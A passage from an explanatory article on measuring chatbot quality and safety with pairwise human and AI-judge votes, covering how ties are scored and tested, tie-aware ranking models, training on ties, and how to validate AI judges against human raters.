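The researchers also repeated the comparisons for four models with two other AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the Chinese model GLM-5. Both gave the same harmlessness answers as Gemma at least 94 per cent of the time. On helpfulness, they agreed with Gemma more than 90 per cent of the time for two of the models, but only 74 to 79 per cent for the other two. The researchers read these cases and found that the new judges mostly preferred the same response as Gemma but called fewer ties. The helpfulness tie rates in the table therefore partly reflect how large a difference Gemma needed to name a winner. The close agreement on harmlessness shows that Gemma was not unusual among AI judges, but all three could be missing differences that people notice.

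### Testing safety without a comparison

To measure safety directly, the researchers ran three tests that do not compare responses with the originals.

| Test | What it measures | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, an AI safety classifier | Share of responses that it accepts as safe | 91.5% to 100% |
| HarmBench | Share of 400 harmful requests that the model carries out | 0.25% to 38.8% |
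| XSTest | Share of 200 requests deserving refusal that the model refuses | 81.5% to 95.5% |

The HarmBench results show that a tie rate is a poor guide to absolute safety. Gemma judged Mistral 7B's responses from before and after training to be tied on harmlessness in 95.7 per cent of comparisons, yet the trained model carried out 38.8 per cent of the HarmBench requests. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the prompts were different. Both Qwen models had tie rates of 100 per cent after training and carried out no more than 1 per cent of the requests.

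Manoranjan and colleagues blame the original Mistral models for the weak results. That is plausible, but they give HarmBench rates only for the trained models, so the size of any change is unclear. For the most severe LinguaSafe prompts, however, they report that Llama Guard accepted 96.0 per cent of Mistral 7B's new responses and 92.9 per cent of its original ones. These figures are more informative than a tie rate because they show both how safe the responses were and whether they had become safer.

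In the XSTest results, models that did not refuse often answered a harmless version of the question. When asked about "terminating" people, one model declined and then explained how to dismiss an employee lawfully. Llama Guard accepted at least 97.5 per cent of the responses that were not refusals.

These tests provide much of the information missing from the ties, at least for short conversations in English. But the classifiers that scored the responses are also AI models, and they may miss the same problems as the AI judge. The workers judged only which response was more harmless. Also asking them "Is either response unsafe?" would have provided a human estimate of absolute safety for a small extra cost.

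### Tie rates among hired raters

MultiPref gives a better idea of how often hired raters call ties on more ordinary prompts. *ResponseRank* reports that ties made up 26.3 per cent of individual overall ratings on the 9,846 pairs that remained after excluding any with a very long response. That is lower than the 36 per cent for both kinds of tie on Arena, but MultiPref's raters could also say that one response was only slightly better, which probably turned some would-be ties into decisive votes.

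An overall tie rate can hide large differences between criteria. MultiPref records a zero when a rater found the responses equal on a criterion, so a researcher can compare ties across criteria for the same raters and response pairs. Harmlessness probably has the most ties, since most everyday prompts are innocent.

A very high tie rate on harmlessness would mean something different for harmless prompts than it does in *SHARD*. When someone asks how to clean a jumper, two harmless responses are almost no evidence of how careful the chatbots are. One prompt in *SHARD* asked for a nurse's home address. The original and rewritten responses were both refusals, and a tie on that prompt is at least some evidence that the rewriting had not weakened the chatbot's caution.

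## Scoring a comparison when many votes are ties

Suppose a company compares its new chatbot with its old one on harmlessness. It shows 200 raters one pair of responses each, with every pair from a different prompt. The new chatbot wins 30 votes and loses 14, and the other 156 (78 per cent) are ties. The company could truthfully report that the new chatbot won 68 per cent of the votes that were not ties, or 15 per cent of all votes.

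### Four summaries of the same votes

| Summary | Calculation | Result | What it measures | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate with ties dropped | 30 / 44 | 68.2% | How often the new chatbot wins when a rater names a winner | Suggests a large improvement, although most raters named no winner |
| Win rate with ties as half-wins | (30 + 78) / 200 | 54.0% | The average result if a tie is worth half a point | Would be the same for 108 wins, 92 losses and no ties |
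| Wins as a share of all votes | 30 / 200 | 15.0% | How often a rater prefers the new chatbot | Looks like a heavy defeat, although the old chatbot won only 7% |
| Net advantage | (30 − 14) / 200 | 8 points | How many more raters in every hundred preferred the new chatbot than the old one | Would also be the same for 108 wins and 92 losses |

The 15 per cent figure is the most misleading by itself, because readers expect two equal chatbots to have win rates of 50 per cent. A company would be most tempted to advertise the 68 per cent figure. The half-win rate and the net advantage contain the same information, since the half-win rate is always 50 per cent plus half the net advantage. A researcher who publishes the numbers of wins, losses and ties lets readers calculate all four figures.

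The treatment of ties can also change which model ranks higher. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests nine models that judge AI-generated videos. One of them, VisionReward, had no preference on 21 per cent of pairs. It ranks second if ties are left out and seventh if they count as errors. PickScore, which had no ties, ranks fifth if ties are left out and second if they count as errors.

### Testing for a difference

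If neither chatbot were better, each decisive vote would be like a coin toss. The sign test asks how often 44 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 14, in either direction:

p = 2 × (chance of 30 or more heads in 44 tosses) ≈ 0.023

A result this uneven would happen by luck about once in 43 studies. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference is statistically significant.

The sign test leaves out the 156 ties because they favour neither chatbot, but they matter for the size of the difference. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the net advantage is

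net advantage ± 1.96 × √((share of decisive votes − net advantage²) / number of comparisons)

Here the interval is 0.08 ± 0.064, or 1.6 to 14.4 points. Raters probably find the new chatbot less harmful, but its advantage could be tiny. The win rate among decisive votes is just as uncertain, with an interval of roughly 53 to 80 per cent.

Testing the half-win rate of 54 per cent as if it were 108 wins out of 200 would be a mistake. It treats the 156 undecided raters as if each had tossed a coin, which adds random variation that the real votes don't have. The p-value would be about 0.29, and the company would conclude that it had found no difference.

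### How many comparisons a study needs

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a formula for planning a study. For a 90 per cent chance of a significant result,

decisive votes needed ≈ 2.63 / (true win rate − 0.5)²

The researcher then divides by the share of votes that will be decisive. The table rounds the results to the nearest ten.

| Tie rate | Comparisons needed if the new chatbot wins 68.2% of decisive votes | Comparisons needed if it wins 56% |
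|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 730 |
| 11.4% (the median for pairs of models on Chatbot Arena) | 90 | 820 |
| 50% | 160 | 1,460 |
| 78% | 360 | 3,320 |

The company's 200 comparisons were too few by this standard. Even if the true win rate is 68.2 per cent, a second study of the same size would reach significance only about two times in three.

The table holds the win rate among decisive votes constant. If the net advantage stays constant instead, more ties make a difference easier to detect. An 8-point advantage takes about 360 comparisons to detect with a tie rate of 78 per cent, but about 1,640 with no ties, because in 200 comparisons, 30 wins against 14 losses is a much clearer result than 108 against 92. In practice, more ties usually make a difference harder to detect, since closely matched models tend to have both more ties and more even decisive votes.

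The same paper recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes. With a 78 per cent tie rate, 50 decisive votes would take about 227 comparisons. If the pilot shows a win rate within about five points of 50 per cent, the full study will need about a thousand or more decisive votes. A researcher who can't collect that many could choose prompts on which the chatbots are more likely to differ. For harmlessness, that would mean fewer requests for recipes and more for dangerous advice. The result would then apply to risky prompts rather than everyday use.

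The paper also estimates how many votes are needed to compare a fairly close pair of Arena models under different treatments of ties. The estimate is 186 votes if ties are dropped, 300 if they count as half-wins, and 385 if they all count against the same model. The rise from 186 to 300 overstates how many more votes half-wins require, because the formula assumes that votes vary as much as coin tosses, and votes vary less when ties count as half-wins. A researcher who allows for this needs almost the same total number of comparisons whether ties are dropped or counted as half-wins.

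### When several raters judge one prompt

These calculations assume that the 200 votes are independent. Suppose that the company had instead shown 40 pairs to five raters each. Votes on the same pair tend to match, because all five raters see the same dangerous sentence or the same careful warning. A standard correction divides the number of votes by

1 + (raters per pair − 1) × correlation between votes on the same pair

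If the correlation is 0.3, the divisor is 2.2, so 200 votes contain about as much information as 91 independent ones. The interval for the net advantage widens to between −1.5 and 17.5 points, and the p-value rises to about 0.10, so the difference between 30 wins and 14 losses is no longer significant.

There is also a limit to how much adding raters to a single prompt helps. If votes on the same pair of responses have a correlation of 0.3, a thousand of them provide little more information about which chatbot is better overall than three independent votes.

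*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that correlation between votes on the same prompt made almost no difference to its Chatbot Arena results. But more than 99.9 per cent of prompts in that data had only one vote for a given pair of models, so votes could rarely be correlated in this way. The result therefore doesn't show that researchers can ignore correlation when five people rate each prompt.

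The researcher can deal with the problem by resampling whole prompts, as with agreement scores. More simply, the researcher can reduce each panel to one result, such as the response with more votes, and apply the sign test to those results. A similar problem arises when one rater judges many pairs, because that person's habits affect all of the judgments.

### Showing that two chatbots are about equal

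Suppose the company had stopped after 100 comparisons, with 15 wins, 7 losses and 78 ties. The proportions are the same as before, but the p-value is now 0.13 because there are fewer votes. The interval for the net advantage runs from about −1 to 17 points, so a researcher who reported "no difference" would be overlooking the possibility of a large one.

To show that two chatbots are about equal, a researcher has to decide before anyone votes how large a difference would matter. If the limit is a net advantage of 10 points in either direction, the researcher can claim equivalence when the votes rule out a larger difference. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one for each direction. This gives the same answer as checking whether a 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within the limits.

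For the 200 comparisons, that interval is 2.6 to 13.4 points, so the company can claim equivalence within 15 points but not within 10. This is consistent with the sign test finding a difference, because a real difference can be smaller than the limit. Justifying the limit is harder, since 15 points might be acceptable for tone but not for instructions that could injure someone.

A result with no losses may also be weaker than it looks. If the true loss rate is q, the chance of seeing no losses in 50 independent pairs is (1 − q)⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when q is 5.8 per cent, so 5.8 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on the loss rate. The new chatbot could still give the more harmful response as often as about once in 17 comparisons. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 independent pairs without a loss. The bound applies only to harm that raters notice, on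 prompts like those in the test.

### Three ways to turn ties into a score

A leaderboard covers many chatbots, and raters may never compare some pairs directly. The Bradley–Terry model handles this by giving each chatbot a score. A chatbot with score a beats one with score b with probability exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). Chiang and colleagues adopted this model for Chatbot Arena in place of Elo because it was better suited to statistical estimation. The formula does not include ties, and the site's calculation counts each tie as half a win for each chatbot.

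Two older extensions give ties a probability of their own. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind both. Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that judges can't perceive very small differences, so they call a tie unless the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold. In their model,

chance that A wins = u / (u + kv)

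chance that B wins = v / (v + ku)

and the rest of the probability goes to ties. The number k is at least 1, and a larger k means a higher threshold and more ties.

Davidson (1970) started from a principle known as Luce's choice axiom. It implies that A's wins and B's wins should be in the same ratio as their strengths, however many people choose a tie. Davidson also wanted ties to be most common between equal competitors. In this model,

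chance that A wins = u / (u + v + m√(uv))

chance that B wins = v / (u + v + m√(uv))

chance of a tie = m√(uv) / (u + v + m√(uv))

If m is 0, there are no ties and the formula becomes Bradley–Terry again.

Leaderboards often convert strengths to the Elo scale, on which the gap between two models is 400 × log₁₀(u / v). The company's votes give three different gaps:

| Method | Gap in favour of the new chatbot | New chatbot's expected win rate if raters had to choose |
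|---|---|---|
| Ties as half-wins | 28 points | 54% |
| Rao–Kupper | 74 points | 60% |
| Davidson | 132 points | 68% |
| Ties dropped | 132 points | 68% |

With half-wins, u / v is 54 / 46, because each tie counts as evidence that the chatbots are equally good. Davidson's model accounts for the ties through m, which is about 7.6 here, and u / v remains 30 / 14. For a single pair of chatbots, dropping the ties gives the same ratio.

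The Rao–Kupper gap is calculated from both chatbots' win rates. The new chatbot won 15 per cent of votes, so u / (u + kv) = 0.15 and kv / u = 5.67. The old one won 7 per cent, so ku / v = 13.29. Dividing the second result by the first gives (u / v)² = 2.34, so u / v is about 1.53. Multiplying them gives k² = 75.3, so k is about 8.7.

In the Rao–Kupper model, raters vote for a chatbot only when they perceive a difference larger than a threshold. When the threshold is high, a small difference in strength can produce 30 wins against 14 losses, just as a country whose people are slightly taller on average than another's may have twice the proportion of people over two metres. If the tie rate rises while the ratio of wins to losses stays the same, the model's estimate of the gap falls from 132 points towards 66.

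The company's votes can't show which model is right, because Rao–Kupper and Davidson both reproduce the 30 wins, 14 losses and 156 ties exactly. But the methods predict different results if the raters who called a tie had to pick a winner. Counting ties as half-wins implies that these raters would split evenly, Davidson's model implies that they would split in the same proportion as the raters who picked a winner, and the Rao–Kupper model predicts a split in between. The company could test this by removing the tie button and showing the same pairs to new raters. Until someone does so, readers shouldn't compare a gap of 132 points on one leaderboard with a gap of 28 on another that treats ties differently.

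With a tie rate as high as 78 per cent, it may be better to treat whether the rater saw a difference and which response won as separate questions. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a model of this kind for data in which an AI judge mentions only a few of the possible differences between two texts. One part of the model predicts whether the judge will mention a feature, and the other predicts which text will win on it. For the company's votes, the corresponding estimates would be 22 per cent for the first question and 68 per cent for the second. Readers would see how rarely raters noticed a difference and which response they favoured when they did.

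Graded votes also require deciding how many points each grade is worth. *Before the Action* (2026), which tests how well language models propose hypotheses, gives a model 1 point if the AI judge finds its answers significantly better, 0.75 if they are better and 0.5 for a tie, then combines the results with Davidson's model. These points place a slight win exactly halfway between a tie and a clear win, which is convenient but arbitrary.

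### Rankings of many models

On a large leaderboard, the choice of scoring method affects the gaps between chatbots more than their order. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, applied 30 versions of these models to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 chatbots. About 20 per cent of the votes were ties. Across the 12 rankings they examined closely, the top chatbots stayed in similar positions, while those lower down moved more.

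Some of this stability is expected mathematically, because Davidson's model and the half-win rule always rank chatbots in the same order when every pair is compared equally often. Arena's pairs aren't compared equally often, so the two rankings can differ there.

The original Rao–Kupper and Davidson models predicted ties poorly, with errors of more than 10 per cent. Both use a single number to set the tie rate for all pairs of chatbots, although some chatbots write much more alike than others. When Ameli and colleagues let that number vary from pair to pair, the error fell by a factor of about a hundred. Their main version has 2,580 adjustable numbers for ties and only 3,455 pairs, so its close fit to the existing votes is not surprising.

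*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) tested how ties affect the ranking of models that rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone. The researchers replaced a growing share of the comparisons between models with artificial ties, counting each tie as half a win. When half the comparisons were ties, the ranking still had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking based on the models' average scores.

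In another test, nine models classified online comments as toxic or not. When the researchers reduced the models' answers to yes or no, 88 per cent of comparisons became ties. The ranking still matched the models' accuracy closely (correlation 0.93), but the gaps between their Bradley–Terry scores nearly disappeared. The top model was right 90 per cent of the time and the bottom one 75 per cent, yet their scores implied that the top one would win only 58 per cent of comparisons between them. With gaps that small, a ranking needs many more comparisons to settle, as the researchers concluded. No people voted in either test, and the artificial ties fell at random, whereas real ties are probably more common between models of similar quality.

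Ties can also produce patterns that look like mistakes. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, treat it as a contradiction if A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. Their method discards sets of comparisons that contain too many contradictions. But the Rao–Kupper model predicts this pattern when two differences are each too small to notice but add up to one that is noticeable. Discarding such comparisons could remove accurate votes along with careless ones.

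### How few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. They counted ties as half-wins, as Chatbot Arena does.

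| Data | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| WebDev Arena, for website design | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, for chatbots that search the web | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Removing two votes from the Chatbot Arena data made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. Both votes were losses by the second-placed version, to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. A loss to a much weaker opponent has a large effect on a Bradley–Terry score because it is so unlikely under the model.

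These are the most damaging votes the search could find, and removing two votes at random would very rarely change the leader. The basketball result suggests that the problem isn't limited to chatbots. The two versions of GPT-4 were nearly equal, and a leaderboard should have shown that. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more stable because it used expert raters and carefully chosen prompts. But it had only six models, so the top two may simply have been further apart.

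The company can run the same check by hand. If it removes three of its 30 wins, the p-value rises to 0.06 and the result is no longer significant. It would have to remove 17 wins to put the old chatbot ahead. The direction of the result is fairly secure, but its significance depends on a few votes.

### Training on ties

Developers who train preference models often discard ties, as Bai and colleagues did with the weakest preferences. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 also kept only pairs with a clear difference for one stage of training. Doing the same would leave the company with 44 of its 200 votes.

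Discarding ties also loses information that the decisive votes don't contain. A preference model trained only on decisive votes might learn that people favour responses with more warnings, but it would have no examples of pairs in which one response had more warnings and nobody cared. It could then give the responses in such a pair quite different scores, and the developer would train the chatbot to produce a difference that most people don't notice.

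*Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on AI-generated video, reports that a preference model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula often gave tied videos clearly different scores. When the researchers used a version of the formula with a separate probability for ties, the score differences between tied videos clustered near zero, while clear winners kept a large lead. This change makes the model's scores match the votes more closely, but it doesn't guarantee better videos.

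Chen and colleagues tested ties in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate preference model. When they added closely matched pairs to the training data for translation and summarisation, ordinary DPO performed worse. It treated each of these pairs as a clear preference for the slightly better response. Versions of DPO based on the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which treated the same pairs as ties, showed no such decline.

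The ties also kept the trained models closer to the original model. When two responses tie, there is no reason to make either more likely relative to the other, so ties discourage unnecessary changes. This can be useful because a model that moves too far from its starting point may learn to exploit faults in its training data. However, the ties in this study came from automatic scores, not people. The researchers also assumed that equally good responses would tie half the time, which may be wrong for harmlessness.

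*EditReward* (2025), on AI image editing, uses a different method for ties in which one image follows the instruction better and the other looks better. The researchers turn each of these ties into two training examples, one with each image as the winner. They report smoother training and more consistent gains on validation data. If a preference model gives only one overall score, the two examples have the same effect as half a win for each image, since they pull the score in opposite directions. The method can teach more only if the model also learns which quality each win refers to. Chatbot developers could try it with ties between a more helpful response and a more honest one, if raters had judged helpfulness and honesty separately.

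Keeping ties doesn't always help. *RENEW* (2026) trains models to predict what will happen in simple puzzle games, using simulated preferences between pairs of predictions. It either excludes ties or counts them as half a win for each side. The table shows the models' prediction errors, so lower is better.

| Game | Training method | Ties excluded | Ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Ordinary | 0.023 | 0.021 |
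| Maze | RENEW | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Sliding puzzle | Ordinary | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Sliding puzzle | RENEW | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing game | Ordinary | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing game | RENEW | 0.078 | 0.085 |

The differences were small and inconsistent, and with only five runs of each version, most could be due to chance. A tie in this study meant two predictions had exactly the same error. Human ties are less precise and may be much more common, so the effect of keeping them could be larger or more harmful.

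A tie can also be seen as the weakest degree of preference, and there is some evidence that preference strength is useful in training. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, a model can learn that B is probably better than C without training on that comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains preference models on these differences in strength, which it estimates from clues such as how quickly a rater answered or how many raters agreed. In tests with simulated response times, it matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry method with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the response times, so it came from the information in them.

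Most of this evidence comes from videos, images, translations and simulations, and none of these studies trained a chatbot on people's ties about harmlessness. A developer who has such ties can train one preference model with them and one without, then compare how well they predict new votes. The new votes should include ties, because a test on decisive votes alone can't show whether a model gives equally good responses similar scores.

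## Checking an AI judge against human ratings

An AI judge can compare far more responses than most research teams could afford to have people compare. A thousand comparisons by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost about three to four dollars, based on figures in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026). Five human votes on each of a thousand pairs, at ten cents a vote, would cost 500 dollars before fees. Many researchers therefore collect votes on a small sample of pairs, show that an AI judge agrees with those votes, and use the judge to rate the rest.

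Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 language-technology papers in which people had evaluated long pieces of generated text. Half of the papers also used AI judges, and a fifth of those used the judges on some qualities that no person had rated. The typical human evaluation had three raters and 170 samples. None used a statistical calculation to choose the sample size, and only about half of the papers with more than one rater reported how well the raters agreed. When a paper doesn't report this, an AI judge's agreement with the human ratings is hard to interpret, because readers don't know how reliable those ratings were.

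### Running the check

Researchers should choose the human-rated sample at random from the pairs the judge will rate, because a judge that does well on recipes and cover letters may do badly on requests for dangerous advice. Each pair needs at least three votes, and preferably five, from raters who see the same question and answers as the judge. The judge should see every pair twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time. If the researcher adjusts the judge's instructions to improve its score, the final check needs fresh pairs, since the score on the old ones will be too high.

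The researcher then compares the judge's votes with the majority label and with each rater's vote. The first comparison excludes pairs without a majority label, so the study should report how many there were and how the judge voted on them. These are often the hardest pairs, and leaving them out usually makes the judge look better. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) warns that forcing a single correct label onto items with several defensible answers can change which judge a researcher selects.

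### A worked example with many ties

Suppose five raters vote on harmlessness for each of 100 pairs. On ten pairs they split two, two and one, so those pairs have no majority label. The table compares an AI judge's votes with the majority label on the other 90.

| | Majority label A | Majority label tie | Majority label B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge votes A | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Judge votes tie | 1 | 54 | 1 |
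| Judge votes B | 1 | 8 | 7 |

The judge matches the majority label on 69 pairs, fewer than the 72 that a program would match by always voting for a tie.

| | AI judge | Program that always votes tie |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority label | 77% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Correct on the 18 pairs where most raters named a winner | 83% | 0% |

The useless program scores higher on both raw agreement and AC1. The 82 per cent agreement on harmlessness in *SHARD*'s 50-pair human check could likewise overstate how good its judge is, because the judge called nearly every pair a tie.

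Accuracy on decisive votes reveals the program's weakness, but here it is based on only 18 pairs. The judge got 15 of them right, and its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 94 per cent. At this tie rate, getting 100 decisive pairs would require collecting votes on about 560 pairs.

The researcher also has to say how to score a pair when the judge calls a tie but the human raters chose a winner. The judge's accuracy is 83 per cent if these ties count as errors and 94 per cent if they are left out. The difference can be much larger when a judge calls more ties. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), AI judges compared search results for relevance and were right at least 85 per cent of the time when they named a winner, but they called a tie on roughly 24 to 45 per cent of pairs.

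Accuracy on decisive votes is not enough either, because it ignores the 18 pairs on which the judge named a winner but most raters saw no winner. In the example, the judge gave ten of these pairs to A and eight to B, and it favours A by two pairs overall, as the raters do. If it had given all 18 to A, perhaps because A's responses were longer, A would have won 26 pairs and B eight, but the judge's accuracy on decisive votes would still be 83 per cent. Only the full table of judge votes against human votes shows both kinds of error.

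A judge can also call too few ties. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, derives its judge's preferences from separate scores, which are rarely equal. The judge agreed with 72.4 per cent of the human votes that chose a winner. With ties included, agreement fell to between 51 and 53 per cent, and kappa was no higher than 0.28. Treating small score differences as ties barely helped.

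Researchers also need a suitable rate of agreement between humans to compare with the AI judge's results. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, usefully reports agreement with and without ties, but it compares these results with the MT-Bench figures of 63 and 81 per cent, which are a poor guide to how often people would agree about emotional support.

### Is the judge as good as another rater?

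An AI judge can agree with a majority label or an average rating more often than two people agree with each other, even if it is no better at rating than either person, because combining ratings evens out some individual mistakes.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4 with six human raters on the notes that programmers write to explain changes to their code. On the 200 notes that most divided the raters, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha), while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. The gap shrank when the researchers compared each rater with the median of the other five. Agreement was then 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead could have been chance.

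Choosing items because people disagreed about them also makes the judge look better than it is. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat human raters by 0.43. He et al. then put one of the three human raters in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater appeared to beat the other two by 0.39 to 0.48. The other two looked bad because the researchers had picked the items on which they differed.

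*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test for comparing an AI judge with individual raters. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the judge or that rater more often matches the others. If the votes on a pair are A, A and tie, and the judge votes A, the judge scores higher than the rater who voted tie and the same as the other two. The judge gets a small allowance for being cheaper, and it passes if its score with that allowance is significantly higher than the scores of at least half the raters.

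This procedure assumes that the same people rate every item, which is rare in crowdwork. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *AltRA-Test* by replacing one of three human votes on each item with the judge's vote and recalculating alpha. They repeat this on many random resamples of the items, and pass the judge if they are confident that it increases disagreement by no more than 10 per cent. In MultiPref, for example, alpha among people was 0.28, so disagreement was 0.72 and a passing judge could lower alpha by at most about 0.07. Alpha rose to 0.33 with votes from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell to 0.12 with votes from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

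Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The result depended heavily on the task. All 11 judges that rated text passed on one set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness, where alpha among people was 0.31 and every judge lowered it to 0.18 or less. About 100 items were often enough to decide whether a judge passed, although a researcher with many ties will need more to assess the votes that weren't ties.

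Passing the test means little if the human raters hardly agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random could pass when alpha among the raters was below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The test also can't find mistakes that the judge shares with the raters.

### Ties that hide a difference

An AI judge's instructions can change what its tie votes mean. Zhao and colleagues wrote pairs of responses in which one was plain and the other displayed source titles, sentence numbers and similar signs of research. Such displays easily sway AI judges. On one set of pairs with the same substance, GPT-5.5 chose the response with citations 86 per cent of the time. When the researchers strictly instructed it to ignore the citations, it correctly called a tie every time.

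The researchers suspected that such instructions would also produce ties where one response was better. They wrote 100 pairs in which both responses reached the correct answer, but a necessary step was missing or weakened in the one with citations. In another 100 pairs, the plain response was only slightly more specific.

Two graduate students who knew how to evaluate language models judged these pairs, along with 200 pairs meant to be equivalent. They did not know which response the researchers expected to win.

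| Pairs | Number | Raters gave the same label | What both raters said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to be equivalent | 200 | 92% | Equivalent on 183 |
| Plain response slightly more specific | 100 | 96% | Plain response better on 1 |
| Response with citations missing a step | 100 | 100% | Plain response better on 91 |

A tie is correct for nearly all the equivalent pairs. It is also reasonable for the slightly different pairs, since the raters rarely preferred either response. For most pairs with a missing step, however, a tie fails to record a difference that both raters saw.

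The AI judges produced many ties of this last kind. One set of instructions told them to put correctness first but let them use missing support to choose between two correct answers. Under these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better response in 71.5 per cent of comparisons and called a tie in the rest. DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the better response in 79 per cent. Claude called a tie on 42 of the 100 pairs, apparently counting any pair it tied in at least one order of the two responses. According to the researchers' figures, people had called a tie on only five of those 42.

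The strictest instructions required a tie whenever both final answers were correct. GPT-5.5 chose the better response in only 2 per cent of comparisons under these instructions, but this mostly followed from that rule. The results from the milder instructions are more worrying, because ordinary studies use similar wording.

A simpler check would not have revealed the problem, because the judges chose the correct response at least 93 per cent of the time when the other response had a wrong final answer.

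Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost decisions by splitting the judging into two steps. The judge first listed each response's facts, reasoning steps and missing support, leaving out the citations, and then compared the two lists. The three commercial judges chose the better response 97 to 100 per cent of the time. However, the judge is already partly evaluating the responses when it lists missing support, and the method costs more than five times as much.

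The researchers built the pairs from templates, and two raters agreed perfectly, which suggests the missing step was fairly easy to spot. Real differences between chatbot responses may be harder to classify. The design is still worth copying for harmlessness. A researcher could remove a safety warning from some responses, confirm that raters notice, and count how often the judge calls those pairs a tie.

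### Which people the judge agrees with

A judge's agreement with people also depends on who voted. Jha tested three AI judges on samples of 2,500 pairs from MultiPref, where crowdworkers and experts often disagree. All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers' majority label than with the experts'.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Gap in points | Reversed its verdict when the order changed |
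|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 | 23.7% |

The agreement figures cover only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. When all pairs are included, the gaps shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three could be due to chance. Each group had only two raters per pair, so the way the analysis labels split votes may account for part of the gaps. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' tastes from their training data, but could not test this.

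The order of the responses and the output format each affected the verdicts much more than the choice of raters affected agreement. In a test on 500 pairs, one judge gave its answers both as a bare number and inside a short block of structured text, and the two sets matched only 47.2 per cent of the time. Of the reversals, 146 went from A to B and three from B to A. A researcher who checks a judge in one format therefore cannot assume that the result holds in another.

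### AI annotators and crowdworkers on the same texts

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared AI models with crowdworkers on classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The researchers gave the same written rules to 13 language models, 165 crowdworkers and themselves (three doctoral students). Each crowdworker classified 20 texts from one study.

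Average agreement with the students (alpha) was 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowdworkers. The models agreed more closely with the students in 11 of the 14 studies. Both averages are low partly because half of the texts were those the models had disagreed on most.

These tasks resemble chatbot rating only loosely. Annotators read one text at a time and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a speech used moral language. They did not compare two responses, call ties or say which response they would prefer to receive. The closest equivalent in chatbot rating would be deciding whether a response breaks a detailed written rule about harm. The researchers also drafted the annotation rules with help from GPT-5.5, which may have made them easier for AI models to follow. However, the main findings held in three studies that used original, more detailed rules.

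Clearer instructions improved agreement as much as better annotators did. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64 among the students and from 0.05 to 0.36 among crowdworkers.

### Whether to replace crowdworkers

The case for replacing crowdworkers with an AI judge is strongest when the task is to apply a clear rule many times. AI judges are cheap, and on some tasks they agree with careful people at least as well as crowdworkers do. Some crowdworkers also use AI to answer, so a researcher may already be paying crowdworker rates for AI-generated ratings.

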